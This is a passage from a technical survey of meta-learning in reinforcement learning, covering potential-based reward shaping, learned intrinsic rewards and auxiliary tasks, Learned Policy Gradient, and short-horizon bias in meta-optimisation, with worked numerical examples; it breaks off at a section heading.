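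In a second version, the agent could see the worm only when standing on it, but it planned as though it could see everything that mattered. Trained on the designer's reward, it ate about 0.000009 worms per step, compared with 0.006 for random movement. With the best combination of the two rewards, which weighted the bonus at 0.989 and eating at 0.147, it ate 0.0745 per step. An agent that kept track of where the worm might be ate 0.1153. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward other than the designer's.

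### When an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged

Designers often add bonuses to a reward to speed up learning, a practice known as reward shaping. Sorg recounts a case in which researchers gave a simulated cyclist a small bonus for riding towards its goal but no penalty for riding away, and the cyclist rode in circles.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are free of this problem. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state. Then, for each move from state s to state s′, add

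F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode with states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

In the discounted sum of the bonuses, all the potentials cancel except the first and the last. The last vanishes if Φ is zero at the end of the episode or if discounting shrinks it away. The agent's actions can't change the first, Φ(s₀), so the bonuses shift every policy's return by the same amount and don't change which policy is best.

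Suppose that an agent starts two steps from a goal that pays 1, with γ = 0.9. Without bonuses, walking to the goal returns 0.9, and stepping back and forth forever returns 0. Now add a bonus of 0.8 for each step towards the goal and nothing for a step away:

- Walking to the goal returns 0.8 + 0.9 × (0.8 + 1) = 2.42.
- Stepping back and forth forever returns 0.8 + 0.81 × 0.8 + … = 4.21.

With only a bonus for stepping towards the goal, the agent does better by never arriving. Deriving the bonuses from a potential of 1 at the start, 2 at the next position and 0 at the goal removes this incentive. The first step towards the goal still earns a bonus of 0.8, but stepping back now incurs a penalty of 1.1, and reaching the goal incurs a penalty of 2. Walking to the goal returns 0.8 + 0.9 × (1 − 2) = −0.1, and stepping back and forth returns −1. Both returns are exactly 1 lower than without bonuses,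 so walking to the goal is still better by 0.9.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping, multiplying by a positive constant or adding a constant can make a worse policy look best in some environment. Such a change may still be harmless in a particular environment, but it isn't guaranteed to be.

In the fish example, the best rewards fail even in the environment where Sorg found them. For lifetimes of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, an agent that fully optimised the best reward would eat worms and avoid fish, though fishing scores more in the long run. A potential-based bonus could not have had this effect on an agent with unlimited time. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that such a bonus leads to the same updates as starting the agent with different value estimates. The bonus can help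 or hinder early learning, but its effect wears off with enough training.

Whether a learned reward should be restricted to potential-based bonuses, which leave the optimal policy unchanged, depends on how close the agent will get to optimal behaviour. If it will train for long enough to find the best policy for its reward, the restriction ensures that this policy is also best for the designer's objective. If it won't, the guarantee concerns a policy the agent never reaches, and the restriction may rule out more useful rewards. Sorg found that even the best potential-based reward was suboptimal for some limited agents.

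### Learning the reward during training

Singh and colleagues found their rewards by exhaustive search, which becomes impractical when the reward is a neural network. Sorg et al. (*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*) replaced the search with gradient steps during the agent's lifetime, but for agents that plan with a model of the environment. Zheng, Oh and Singh (*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, 2018) extended the approach to agents that learn by policy gradient. They call the task's reward extrinsic and the learned one intrinsic.

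Their method alternates two updates. In the first, the agent follows the sum of both rewards:

θ′ = θ + α(Gₑₓ + wGᵢₙ) ∇log π(a|s)

Gₑₓ and Gᵢₙ are the returns calculated from the extrinsic and intrinsic rewards, and w sets the weight of the intrinsic one. In the second update, the outer loop changes the weights η of the reward network to raise the extrinsic return alone:

η′ = η + β × dJₑₓ(θ′)/dθ′ × dθ′/dη

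Here β is the outer loop's learning rate. Only the intrinsic return depends on η, so the last factor is

dθ′/dη = αw × [dGᵢₙ/dη] × ∇log π(a|s)

The intrinsic return is a discounted sum of the network's outputs, so its derivative is the discounted sum of their derivatives. The outer score doesn't include intrinsic reward, so the outer loop can't raise that score just by making the network output larger rewards.

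In a simple example, an agent chooses once between left and right. Its only parameter, θ, starts at 0, which gives each action a probability of one half. The intrinsic reward for going right, η, also starts at 0. The agent goes right and receives an extrinsic reward of 1. Here ∇log π is 0.5, so with a step size α = 0.1 and a weight w = 1 on the intrinsic reward, θ moves to θ′ = 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05. A small increase in η would have raised θ′ by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 times that increase. The slope of the extrinsic score at θ′ is about 0.5, so the meta-gradient is about 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 and η goes up. If the extrinsic reward had been −1, η would have gone down by about the same amount.

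In this example, the intrinsic reward just repeats the extrinsic one. It is more useful when extrinsic rewards come late. An intrinsic reward halfway along a route counts towards the return of every action before it, so the outer loop can use it to reward progress well before the extrinsic reward arrives.

The second update, to the reward network, strictly requires new episodes from the updated agent. To reduce the data needed, Zheng and colleagues reused the episode from the first update and reweighted each action by how much more or less likely it had become. A lucky outcome in that episode therefore affects both updates.

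Agents with a learned intrinsic reward beat a standard actor-critic on all 15 Atari games tested, and by more than ten percent on nine. On all but two games, they also beat a version of the actor-critic that received a small constant bonus for staying alive. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because, for each game, Zheng and colleagues tried up to 24 combinations of two extra settings and reported the best, while the standard actor-critic kept its default settings.

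Zheng and colleagues did not tune their method for each task in the tests on simulated robots. They made these tasks harder by adding up the rewards and delivering them only every 20 steps. The learned reward helped on four of the five robots and hurt on the fifth, Ant. They then removed the extrinsic reward from the agent's update, so that it affected the agent only by training the reward network. Compared with agents trained on both rewards, these agents did about as well on three robots, worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah. The inner objective could therefore teach complex movement without directly including the task's reward.

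It is less clear what these reward networks had learned. Zheng and colleagues froze the networks after training on Atari and recorded their outputs over 100,000 steps of play. The reward for a given action varied from state to state, so the networks had learned more than a fixed preference for certain actions. The agent chose actions with higher average rewards more often, as expected of an agent trained on those rewards. But these averages don't show which game events the networks reward.

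The method doesn't require the intrinsic reward to be potential-based, so the reward can change which policy is best. Zheng and colleagues argue that this can be useful, because a limited agent may behave better than it would with the original reward. Later, Devidze's thesis *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) listed keeping the best policy unchanged as one aim among several, alongside interpretability and informativeness, meaning how much a reward speeds up learning. In one of the thesis's methods, the agent learns its own reward online and combines it with an exploration bonus. Devidze tested this on small tasks with rare rewards, some with distracting states added.

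### A reward that covers a whole lifetime

The 2018 method trains a reward for one agent on one task, and its outer score covers only the current episode. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, instead trained one reward function over many lifetimes, each starting with a new random policy and a new task. Like Oh, Hessel and colleagues, they maximised an average over lifetimes in the outer loop, but they scored each lifetime by its lifetime return, the discounted sum of extrinsic rewards across all its episodes, rather than only by the return at the end. An agent that learns quickly therefore scores higher than one that reaches the same level late.

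The agent trains only on the intrinsic reward. A recurrent network produces this reward from everything that has happened in the lifetime so far, including extrinsic rewards from earlier episodes. As with Oh and colleagues' rule, the meta-gradient covers only a limited number of updates, so Zheng and colleagues use a second network to estimate the extrinsic reward still to come in the lifetime. The outer loop adds this estimate to the rewards already observed.

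In a task called Random ABC, a room contains three objects. At the start of each lifetime, A's value is drawn at random from −1 to 1, B's from −0.5 to 0, and C's from 0 to 0.5, and these values stay fixed for the rest of the lifetime. If the agent collects one object per episode and doesn't know the values, the safe choice is C, which is worth 0.25 on average, while A is worth 0. An outer loop that scored single episodes would therefore discourage trying A. But an agent that tries both and then keeps to the better one earns about 0.40 per episode on average from then on. Trying A once loses an average of 0.25 compared with collecting C, and the later gain of about 0.15 per episode makes up for this within two episodes.

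The learned reward produced this strategy. In one lifetime, A was worth 0.2, B −0.5 and C 0.1. The network first rewarded going to A, then C in the second episode, and A again from the third episode on. If the agent visited C first, the network rewarded A next. It penalised B throughout.

Zheng and colleagues designed three other tasks to draw out different kinds of knowledge:

- In Empty Rooms, the agent looks for an invisible goal that stays in one place for 200 episodes. The learned reward favoured places that the agent had not visited until it found the goal, and then favoured the goal alone. A standard novelty bonus kept sending the agent elsewhere after it had found the goal.
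- In Key-Box, the agent must pick up a key, worth nothing in itself, before it can open any box. Agents trained on the extrinsic reward never learned to open one. The learned reward led to nearly optimal exploration, although the task has more than 3 billion states.
- In a changing version of Random ABC, A and C swap values every 250 episodes. The learned reward turned negative for the agent's current behaviour a few episodes before each swap. This made the policy more random, and the agent adapted faster once the values changed.

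The last case shows how far a learned reward can depart from the task reward. Just before a swap, the agent loses intrinsic reward for going to the object that still gives the most task reward. This is the wrong incentive within that episode but is useful over the agent's lifetime.

When Zheng and colleagues limited the reward network's input to the current step, performance dropped sharply, because a network without a history has no record of which places or objects the agent has already tried. Scoring the reward network by episode instead of by lifetime also reduced performance in every task except Empty Rooms.

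These rewards are easy to interpret partly because the worlds are so small that a person can follow the agent to each object and add up the rewards the network gives. But a map of the rewards at one moment describes only part of the objective, because the network's memory changes them over the agent's lifetime. The exploration strategy is in the reward network, and the agent only learns to go wherever that network currently gives reward. Zheng and colleagues describe their method as a special case of RL², the memory-based approach, in which policy gradient updates form part of the memory.

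### New actions and new learning algorithms

Separating the reward from the policy lets researchers replace the agent and keep the reward. Zheng and colleagues tested this in Random ABC with three separate changes: reversing the agent's controls (left meant right and up meant down), adding four diagonal moves, and replacing the actor-critic with a Q-learning agent. The learned reward helped the new agents in all three cases, although the outer loop had trained it only with actor-critic agents that used the original controls.

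The learned reward carried over because it depended on where the agent went, not on which action took it there. A policy depends on what each action does, so the policies that Zheng and colleagues had trained with RL² or MAML did badly when the controls were reversed. Neither method has an obvious way to add new actions or switch to Q-learning.

With the original controls, however, RL² did better than the learned reward, because its network could already move around and find objects. An agent with a learned reward starts from a random policy and has to learn these skills again in each lifetime, though it eventually reached about the same level as RL². It also outperformed MAML.

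The experiments changed the agent and its controls but kept the same room, objects and ranges of object values. They are evidence that a learned reward can be useful to agents other than the one it was trained with. They did not test the reward in a world with other objects or rules, and the fish example is a reason for caution, because a longer lifetime was enough to make the best reward a poor one.

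### Learning what to predict

An outer loop can also help an agent without changing its reward, by giving it extra things to predict. For instance, an agent that learns to predict where a ball will bounce has to represent the ball's position and speed, which may also help it play. Researchers call these predictions auxiliary tasks and usually choose them by hand. STACX's auxiliary heads were partly learned, but they still used the game's own reward. In *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks*, Veeriah, Hessel and colleagues (2019) used the outer loop to learn what the agent should predict.

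They used general value functions, which replace the reward in an ordinary value function with any other signal, called a cumulant, u:

y(s) = E[u₁ + γ₁u₂ + γ₁γ₂u₃ + …]

If the cumulant u is the reward, the prediction y is the usual value function. If u is 1 whenever a ball hits a wall and 0 otherwise, y predicts the number of future bounces, with later ones counting for less. A cumulant and its discounts define a question about the future, to which y is the answer.

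Two networks divide the work. The question network has weights η and calculates cumulants and discounts from the observations that follow a given moment, so it has to wait a few steps before it can produce them. The main network has weights θ and contains the policy, the value function and the answers, all of which draw on one shared representation of the state. Neither questions nor answers play a part in choosing actions. Each inner update is

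θ ← θ − α∇L_main − α∇L_answers

and after several of these the outer loop adjusts η to reduce the sum of L_main over the updates. The outer loss leaves out the error of the answers. A cumulant that was always zero would be perfectly easy to predict, but learning to predict it would not improve the representation, so the outer loop would gain nothing from it.

In their stricter experiment, Veeriah and colleagues trained the shared representation only to answer the discovered questions. The policy and value function were linear functions of this representation, which the main task's updates could not change directly. Agents still learned optimal policies in two small navigation tasks and reached scores comparable to IMPALA's after 200 million frames on three Atari games. They learned almost nothing on the same Atari games when the discovered questions were replaced with hand-designed tasks,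 such as predicting the next reward or learning how to change the pixels in each part of the screen. Agents learned faster, however, when the representation was trained directly on the main task.

The results depended on two hand-chosen settings, the number of questions and the number of updates that the outer loop differentiated through. In one of the navigation tasks, two questions were too few for a good representation, and 128 slowed learning. The number of updates mattered more. The agent learned nothing useful with one or two, performed better as the number rose to 25, and did worse at 50, perhaps because the meta-gradient became noisier.

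An agent normally trains its representation on both the main task and the auxiliary tasks, and in this setting the benefits were less uniform. Veeriah and colleagues tested this on 57 Atari games, and none of the auxiliary tasks, discovered or hand-designed, beat plain IMPALA on all of them. They then looked at the ten games where the pixel task had helped most. The discovered tasks brought large gains over IMPALA on six of these, small gains on two and losses on two. The discovered tasks also did better than the pixel task on this group, although the selection favoured the pixel task.

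Orra, Choudhary and Thakur (2026), in *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading*, applied the same two-network design to stock trading. Their system learns its prediction tasks because a task that suits one market period may not suit the next. On four stock indices, they report higher returns and higher risk-adjusted returns than other trading methods, but the system's largest losses along the way were only similar to those of strong competitors.

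Learned questions change the agent's objective less than a learned reward does. The loss that trains the policy still contains only the task's reward, so the shaping problem does not arise, and a useless question mainly wastes some of the network's capacity and training time. Each prediction is always an expected discounted sum, but the signal being summed is harder to identify because a neural network computes each cumulant from later observations and keeps changing as the agent trains. Veeriah and colleagues judged the questions by how much the answers helped, which does not require knowing what the questions were about.

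## Learned Policy Gradient: a rule that invents its own predictions

Oh and colleagues built Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) to learn both what an agent should predict and how those predictions should change its policy. In an ordinary actor-critic, designers settle both with a value function and bootstrapping. LPG uses its learned predictions directly in policy updates, whereas those in the question-learning system of Veeriah and colleagues improved the agent's representation but did not directly update its policy. Oh and colleagues discovered the rule on 15 toy environments, froze it, and used it to train new agents on Atari games.

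### Predecessors that learned only the policy's objective

Two earlier systems also produced frozen rules for new agents, but only for the policy. *Evolved Policy Gradients* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2018) replaced the policy's loss with a neural network and improved it by evolution strategies. In each round, 256 agents trained from scratch under 64 versions of the loss, and the outer loop compared the versions by the agents' final returns. The network took in the agent's recent states, actions and action probabilities. In most experiments it did not take in the reward, so reward shaped the inner objective only through the outer loop. New agents could still learn, because their observations revealed enough about the task. Houthooft and colleagues added the reward to the inputs when nothing else showed whether a simulated robot should hop forwards or backwards.

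On the kinds of task it had evolved on, the loss trained agents faster than PPO, a widely used hand-designed policy gradient method. The two methods' gradients had a rank correlation of about 0.5, so they changed policies in related but different ways. A loss evolved on a robot ant walking to goals on its right also worked for goals on its left. But when a loss evolved over 128 policy updates trained agents for longer, their performance declined and then collapsed. Houthooft and colleagues fixed this by starting agents, during discovery, from policies that earlier agents had learned.

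Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2019), in *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning using Learned Objectives*, aimed for transfer between entirely different environments. Their system, MetaGenRL, also learns the policy's loss L, but improves it by meta-gradient. A critic Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s, stands in for the outer return:

θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ, η)

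meta-gradient = dQ(s, π(s; θ′))/dη

The critic learns by ordinary bootstrapping, so people still specify what the agent predicts. The table gives average returns on environments not used in discovery. The last two rows are hand-designed algorithms. DDPG adjusts the policy along the critic's gradient.

| Method | Hopper, after discovery on Lunar Lander and HalfCheetah | Lunar Lander, after discovery on HalfCheetah and Hopper |
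|---|---|---|
| MetaGenRL | 2,363 | 18 |
| Evolved Policy Gradients | 8 | −540 |
| RL² | 5 | −479 |
| PPO | 1,894 | 187 |
| DDPG, with later improvements | 2,718 | 288 |

MetaGenRL beat PPO on Hopper but did much worse than PPO on Lunar Lander, while RL² and the evolved loss failed on both. MetaGenRL also depended on its hand-designed critic. When Kirsch and colleagues removed the value estimates from the loss network's inputs, new agents made no meaningful progress.

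### The agent's two outputs and the rule's two targets

For each state, an LPG agent outputs its policy and a vector y of 30 numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, like the probabilities of 30 possible outcomes. Nobody assigned a meaning to these outcomes. They could come to represent value, or something else that helps train the policy. The paper that later added the agent's age to LPG's inputs, *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jackson, Lu and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of which states the agent has visited.

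The agent plays for 20 steps, and then an LSTM goes through them from last to first. At each step it has six inputs:

- the reward r
- whether the episode ended
- the discount factor γ
- the probability that the policy gave to the chosen action
- one number computed from y(s), the prediction for the current state
- one number computed from y(s′), the prediction for the next state

A small network, which is part of the rule, does the compression from 30 numbers to one. The LSTM then produces a target for each of the agent's outputs: a single number π̂ for the policy and a new set of 30 numbers, ŷ, for the prediction. The agent changes its parameters by

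θ ← θ + α[π̂ ∇log π(a|s) − α_y ∇KL(y(s) ‖ ŷ)]

The first term is the policy gradient, with π̂ in the place of G − v(s). The second term moves y towards ŷ, and α_y sets its weight. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(y ‖ ŷ) = sum over all entries of y × log(y/ŷ)

If the vectors had two entries instead of 30, a prediction of (0.5, 0.5) would have a divergence of 0.223 from a target of (0.8, 0.2). Moving the prediction to (0.6, 0.4) would reduce the divergence to 0.105, and it would reach zero when the prediction equalled the target.

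This design can represent an actor-critic. If the compressed form of y(s) equalled v(s), the LSTM could output r + γv(s′) − v(s) as π̂ and a ŷ whose compressed form was r + γv(s′), which would be ordinary one-step bootstrapping. But the architecture doesn't require this, and at the start of discovery ŷ has no meaning because the LSTM's weights are random.

### What the rule leaves out of its inputs

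The LSTM receives the probability of the chosen action, but not the action itself or the observation. The same rule can therefore train an agent with two actions or 18, and the agent can observe either the index of a square or a full screen of pixels.

Leaving out this information also makes it harder for the rule to memorise its training environments. *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a two-lever slot machine. Suppose the first lever pays much more in every training task. A memory-based agent like RL² will learn to pull it at once, whatever rewards it gets, and will fail when the second lever is better. A rule like LPG can't favour the first lever in advance, because its inputs don't distinguish the levers. It can only make a lever more likely because of the rewards that followed. More generally,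 an LPG agent learns the same behaviour if its actions are relabelled. To test whether this property matters, Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues built it into a memory-based system, which then generalised better to reordered observations and actions and to new tasks.

Some overfitting is still possible, since rewards and episode lengths also differ between environments. In preliminary experiments, Oh and colleagues found that clearing the LSTM's memory at the end of each episode improved transfer, because it made environment-specific patterns harder to exploit. Because the rule gets information about a state only through y and the action probability, it can't directly encourage an agent to seek out unfamiliar observations. MetaGenRL's loss doesn't take in observations either, and its designers say it may therefore be unable to learn curiosity.

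### Fifteen toy environments

Oh and colleagues designed three kinds of environment, with five versions of each, to cover basic difficulties of reinforcement learning such as delayed and noisy rewards.

| Kind | Task | Versions | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular grids | Collect objects worth 1 and, in most versions, avoid objects worth −1. Objects keep their places for the agent's whole lifetime. | 7 × 9 to 13 × 13 squares, episodes of up to 50 to 2,000 steps | A table with separate entries for each state |
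| Random grids | The same, with new object positions in every episode | 5 × 7 or 11 × 11 squares, up to 50 to 2,000 steps | A neural network |
| Delayed chains | Choose between two actions at each step. The first choice alone determines whether the episode ends with 1 or −1. | 5 to 30 or 5 to 50 steps, some with random rewards on the way | A table, or a neural network in one version |

Each object in the grids has its own probability of ending the episode when the agent collects it, and its own probability of reappearing later. The sparsest tabular grid, for instance, has one good object and one bad one, and collecting either ends the episode. One of the chains mixes two useful bits with 20 random ones, so the agent must learn which to ignore.

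The chains show why the rule needs y. In a 50-step chain, the first action and the final reward never fall within the same 20-step stretch, so the rule has to bootstrap, as FRODO did in Catch. The agent's prediction must become distinctive at the state just before the reward, then at the states before that, until the distinctive prediction reaches the first choice.

### How the outer loop finds a use for the predictions

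Oh and colleagues apply the policy gradient to the rule itself. If θ_N is the agent after its last update, the basic meta-gradient is

E over environments, E over starting parameters θ₀, of G × ∇ log π(a|s; θ_N)

where the derivative ∇ is now with respect to the rule's weights η, and passes through every update that led to θ_N. Their sliding window covers only five of these updates, whereas a lifetime of 3 million steps in a tabular grid contains about 2,300.

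Learning a good ŷ is harder than learning a good π̂, because π̂ changes the policy immediately and ŷ does not. In a table with separate entries for the policy and for y, a change in ŷ at first alters only y. At the next update, the altered y changes the LSTM's inputs, which changes π̂ and therefore the policy. With a lookahead of one update, the return would therefore give the outer loop no information about how to improve ŷ. Even with a longer lookahead, improving ŷ helps only if the LSTM already makes some use of y, and using y helps only if ŷ already gives it some meaning.

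To stabilise this process, Oh and colleagues added four terms to the outer objective:

G + β₀H(π) + β₁H(y) − β₂π̂² − β₃‖ŷ‖²

H is entropy, which is high when probabilities are spread out and zero when one option has all the probability.

| Term | Weight | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| H(π) | 0.01 or 0.02 | Policies that keep some randomness |
| H(y) | 0.001 | Predictions that do not become too certain |
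| −π̂² | 0.001 | Smaller changes to the policy |
| −‖ŷ‖² | 0.001 | Less aggressive prediction targets |

Ordinary actor-critics put an entropy bonus in the agent's loss. In LPG, the bonus affects only the rule, which has to learn targets that keep agents exploring. The outer objective was therefore somewhat broader than return, and the frozen rule may carry the effects of this broader objective into every new agent.

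The learning rate α and the prediction weight α_y caused another difficulty. If the learning rate is relatively high in one environment and low in another, the best π̂ is small in the first and large in the second, and the outer loop receives contradictory gradients. Oh and colleagues could not balance the settings in advance, because the right values depend on η, which keeps changing. Instead they judged the rule in each environment by its results with the best settings for that environment, and used a bandit, a simple trial-and-error method, to find them. At the start of each lifetime, the bandit picks a setting with a probability proportional to

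exp[(R + ρ/√N)/τ]

R is the average final return of the last ten lifetimes with that setting, and N is the number of lifetimes that have used it. The second term, with ρ = 0.2, gives a larger bonus to settings with fewer trials. The temperature τ = 0.1 controls how strongly selection favours the setting with the highest score. If one setting has an average return of 0.8 after 16 lifetimes and another has 0.6 after four, their scores with the bonuses are 0.85 and 0.70, and the bandit picks the first about 4.5 times as often. The bandit needs many lifetimes in the same environment, so it works only during discovery. For a new environment, a person has to choose α and α_y.

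The full run used 960 parallel lifetimes and about 10 billion steps of play, and took about 24 hours on a 16-core TPU, a processor for neural networks. Early on, the untrained rule tended to make policies completely deterministic, which eventually caused the meta-gradients to explode. Oh and colleagues restarted any lifetime in which this happened. They also calculated the meta-gradient with an actor-critic rather than the simple formula above, so discovery relied on a conventional value function. This function reduced noise in the meta-gradient, but LPG never received its estimates.

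### Does it help to leave the prediction open?

On most of the 15 training environments, new agents learned better with LPG than with A2C, the standard advantage actor-critic algorithm that the outer loop used to train LPG.

Oh and colleagues then built LPG-V, which learns only π̂ and uses a value function trained in the usual way on λ-returns. LPG-V did much worse than LPG and was not clearly better than A2C, and they conclude that learning what to predict is the key to LPG's performance. A value function also gives the rule one number per state, so a larger input is unlikely to explain LPG's advantage. However, LPG learns both what the prediction means and how to update it, while both are fixed by hand in LPG-V, so the comparison can't show how much each contributes. LPG-V also doesn't fully represent MetaGenRL, because it includes other improvements from the LPG work.

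Further experiments removed one part of the method at a time:

- the constraint that the entries of y add up to 1, with a squared error in place of the divergence
- the entropy term for y
- the penalties on large π̂ and ŷ
- the bandit, with fixed settings for each environment instead

Each removal lowered the average score over the training environments and tended to make discovery unstable. LPG-V trained stably without the extra terms but produced a worse rule. Leaving the prediction's meaning open made a better rule possible, but the outer loop needed considerable help from its designers to find it.

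### What the predictions came to mean

To see what y had come to represent, Oh and colleagues placed an agent with a near-optimal policy in a grid world not used in training. They kept the policy fixed and let LPG update only y. Some of the 30 numbers in y became large around the rewarding objects, and these high numbers then spread to neighbouring squares. The true values under that policy form a similar pattern.

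They next tested whether values could be recovered from y. They generated predictions in many grid worlds with γ = 0.995, then trained a small neural network to take the 30 numbers for a state and estimate its true value at discount factors from 0.9 to 0.995. For comparison, they trained another network to do the same from a conventional value estimate at 0.995. On ten new grid worlds, y was almost as informative as the conventional estimate about values at 0.995 and much more informative about values at lower discount factors.

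The advantage of y at lower discounts comes partly from its size, because 30 numbers can distinguish cases that one number can't. At a discount of 0.995, a reward of 1 that arrives after 20 steps has a value of 0.905, the same as a reward of 0.905 that arrives immediately. At a discount of 0.9, the delayed reward is worth only 0.12, while the immediate one is still worth 0.905. No network could recover this difference from the value at 0.995 alone. The result shows that y holds information about several time spans, but a fairer comparison would use a conventional prediction with 30 numbers, such as estimates of how likely different returns are.

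The regression also doesn't show whether LPG uses this information. The regression had access to all 30 numbers, whereas the LSTM receives one number computed from them, and that step may lose much of what the regression recovered. This is a general problem with probes, which are models trained to extract a property from a network's internal quantities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that a network can contain leftover information that its later computation never uses. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) discusses a related concern that a complex probe may infer features that the original network does not use.

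*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) demonstrates the gap in a network that counts objects in images. In the final layer, a probe could accurately read the count from the parts of the network that correspond to the objects, but replacing the contents of those parts did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer, although the probe could barely read the count there. Oh and colleagues' analyses of LPG do not include an equivalent test, which would alter y for one state, for example to raise the value that the regression reads from it, and check whether π̂ changes as it would in an actor-critic. Their results on the training environments are better evidence than the regression that LPG uses y in some way, because many of the episodes are far longer than the 20 steps the rule processes at once.

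A third analysis tested whether LPG's predictions settle. When values are stored in a table, conventional value learning is guaranteed to settle on the expected return. LPG has no such guarantee, and its predictions could in principle cycle or keep growing. Oh and colleagues started two copies of y from different random values and updated both with LPG. Averaged over 128 grid worlds, the divergence between the copies fell almost to zero. In these worlds, y therefore settles on a prediction that depends on the environment and the policy rather than on its starting values. This does not show what y represents, and the experiments did not cover neural-network agents on Atari, where the predictions might behave differently.

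Reading the rule's weights directly is impractical. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, used a version of LPG with about 200,000 parameters and describe neural-network rules in general as almost completely uninterpretable. They considered searching for a formula that imitates LPG, but judged it infeasible because the formula would need hundreds of variables to cover 20 steps of input.

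### From toy environments to Atari

Agents trained with LPG exceeded human scores on 14 of the 57 Atari games, which was notable in 2020 because most of the training environments were small enough for an agent to store in a table. Overall, LPG was still behind A2C and other hand-designed algorithms. It did better than A2C on Tutankham, but it learned slowly on Breakout and settled too early on a mediocre policy in Yars' Revenge. DiscoRL has since far surpassed LPG.

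The transfer was not entirely free of Atari experience. Oh and colleagues chose the best version of the rule, along with the learning rate and prediction weight, by testing on Breakout and Boxing. For Atari they also added a baseline, a function f(s) that learns to predict π̂ for each state. Subtracting it gives the policy update

(π̂ − f(s)) ∇log π(a|s)

which reinforces an action according to how far its target exceeds the usual target in that state. The baseline improved the scores slightly. It is a hand-designed prediction, although what it predicts is the output of the learned rule.

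Oh and colleagues also compared rules learned from three sets of toy environments. The more environments a set contained, the more games the resulting agents played above human level, and the delayed chains were especially helpful. In MetaGenRL, by contrast, adding more kinds of robot to the training did not significantly improve transfer and sometimes made it worse. But the evidence from LPG was thin. Jackson, Jiang and colleagues point out in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) that the three sets differed in both the number and the kind of environments. When they varied the two separately, they found that both mattered.

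Goldie and colleagues found a sign that LPG fits its toy environments too closely. They trained new networks on artificial inputs to imitate the outputs of an LPG rule learned in grid worlds, then used these copies to train agents on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. On average the copies did better than the original, even though they had no further experience of any environment. The researchers suggest that imitation smoothed out some of the original's peculiarities. The results varied widely between runs, and for copies the same size as the original, the difference was within the margin of error.

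## When the outer loop looks only a few updates ahead

Memory limits the lookahead, K, to a small number of updates, such as the five in LPG's sliding window. An outer loop with such a short lookahead favours rules that improve performance quickly, whether or not they work well over the agent's whole lifetime.

### The toy example with a longer lookahead

In the toy example from the background section, the agent starts at θ = 0 and takes steps of size α = 0.1 towards an inner target η, while the outer loss is lowest at θ = 3. Each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap to η, so after K steps

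θ_K = η(1 − 0.9^K)

If the outer loop judges the agent at that point, the best inner target is

η = 3/(1 − 0.9^K)

| Lookahead K | Best inner target η | Outer loss if the agent then trains until it reaches η |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 364.5 |
| 5 | 7.33 | 9.36 |
| 10 | 4.61 | 1.29 |
| 50 | 3.02 | 0.0001 |
| No limit | 3 | 0 |

With K = 1, the best target is 30, because one step covers a tenth of the distance and lands on 3. If the agent keeps training on this target, it reaches 5.7 after the second update and eventually 30. Under the rules chosen with K = 1 and K = 5, the agent ends with a higher outer loss than the 4.5 it had before training.

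An outer loop that keeps adjusting η during a single lifetime can avoid this. Once the agent has reached 3, the best target for the next step is also 3, even with K = 1. A frozen rule isn't corrected this way, but sliding the window along the lifetime during discovery helps because the outer loop then also evaluates late updates. With one-update windows spread evenly over a lifetime of 100 updates, the outer loop in the toy example would settle on an η of about 3.30.

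But a sliding window still gives an early update no credit for anything that happens after its window closes. This typically discourages exploration. If trying unfamiliar actions lowers the return for the next five updates and raises it 100 updates later, a five-update window includes only the drop.

### Short-horizon bias

In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) named this problem and measured it outside reinforcement learning. In their experiments, the outer loop set the learning rate and the momentum, which controls how much of each update carries over into the next.

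The first experiment used an artificial loss in 1,000 dimensions, steep in some directions and shallow in others, with noisy gradients. In the steep directions, noise makes the parameters jump around, and lowering the learning rate immediately reduces the loss this causes. In the shallow directions, progress requires a high learning rate for a long time. An outer loop that looked one step ahead therefore cut the learning rate early, and the expected loss after 250 steps was 63.86. The best fixed settings gave 42.19. A schedule optimised for the loss at step 250 gave 4.25 by keeping the learning rate high for about 50 steps before lowering it.

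When Wu and colleagues removed the noise, the one-step schedule did as well as the long-term one. They also proved that it is optimal, without momentum, when all directions are equally steep and equally noisy. The toy example has no noise and only one direction, so its error comes instead from using a single η for every later update. The toy rule also overshoots, whereas the learning rates in Wu and colleagues' experiments were too small. A short lookahead can therefore distort a rule in different ways, depending on what η controls.

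The bias was also large in real networks. Wu and colleagues fitted learning-rate schedules for a small network that classifies handwritten digits, using lookaheads of 100 to 20,000 updates. After 20,000 updates, the training loss was more than a thousand times as high with the 100-update schedule as with the 20,000-update schedule. The classification errors differed less.

They then adjusted the learning rate during training with a lookahead of five updates. Whatever its starting value, the learning rate soon became very small, and learning slowed. When they removed the noise by using the same batch of data throughout each lookahead, the learning rate became so high that training was unstable.

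### Why a longer lookahead can also fail

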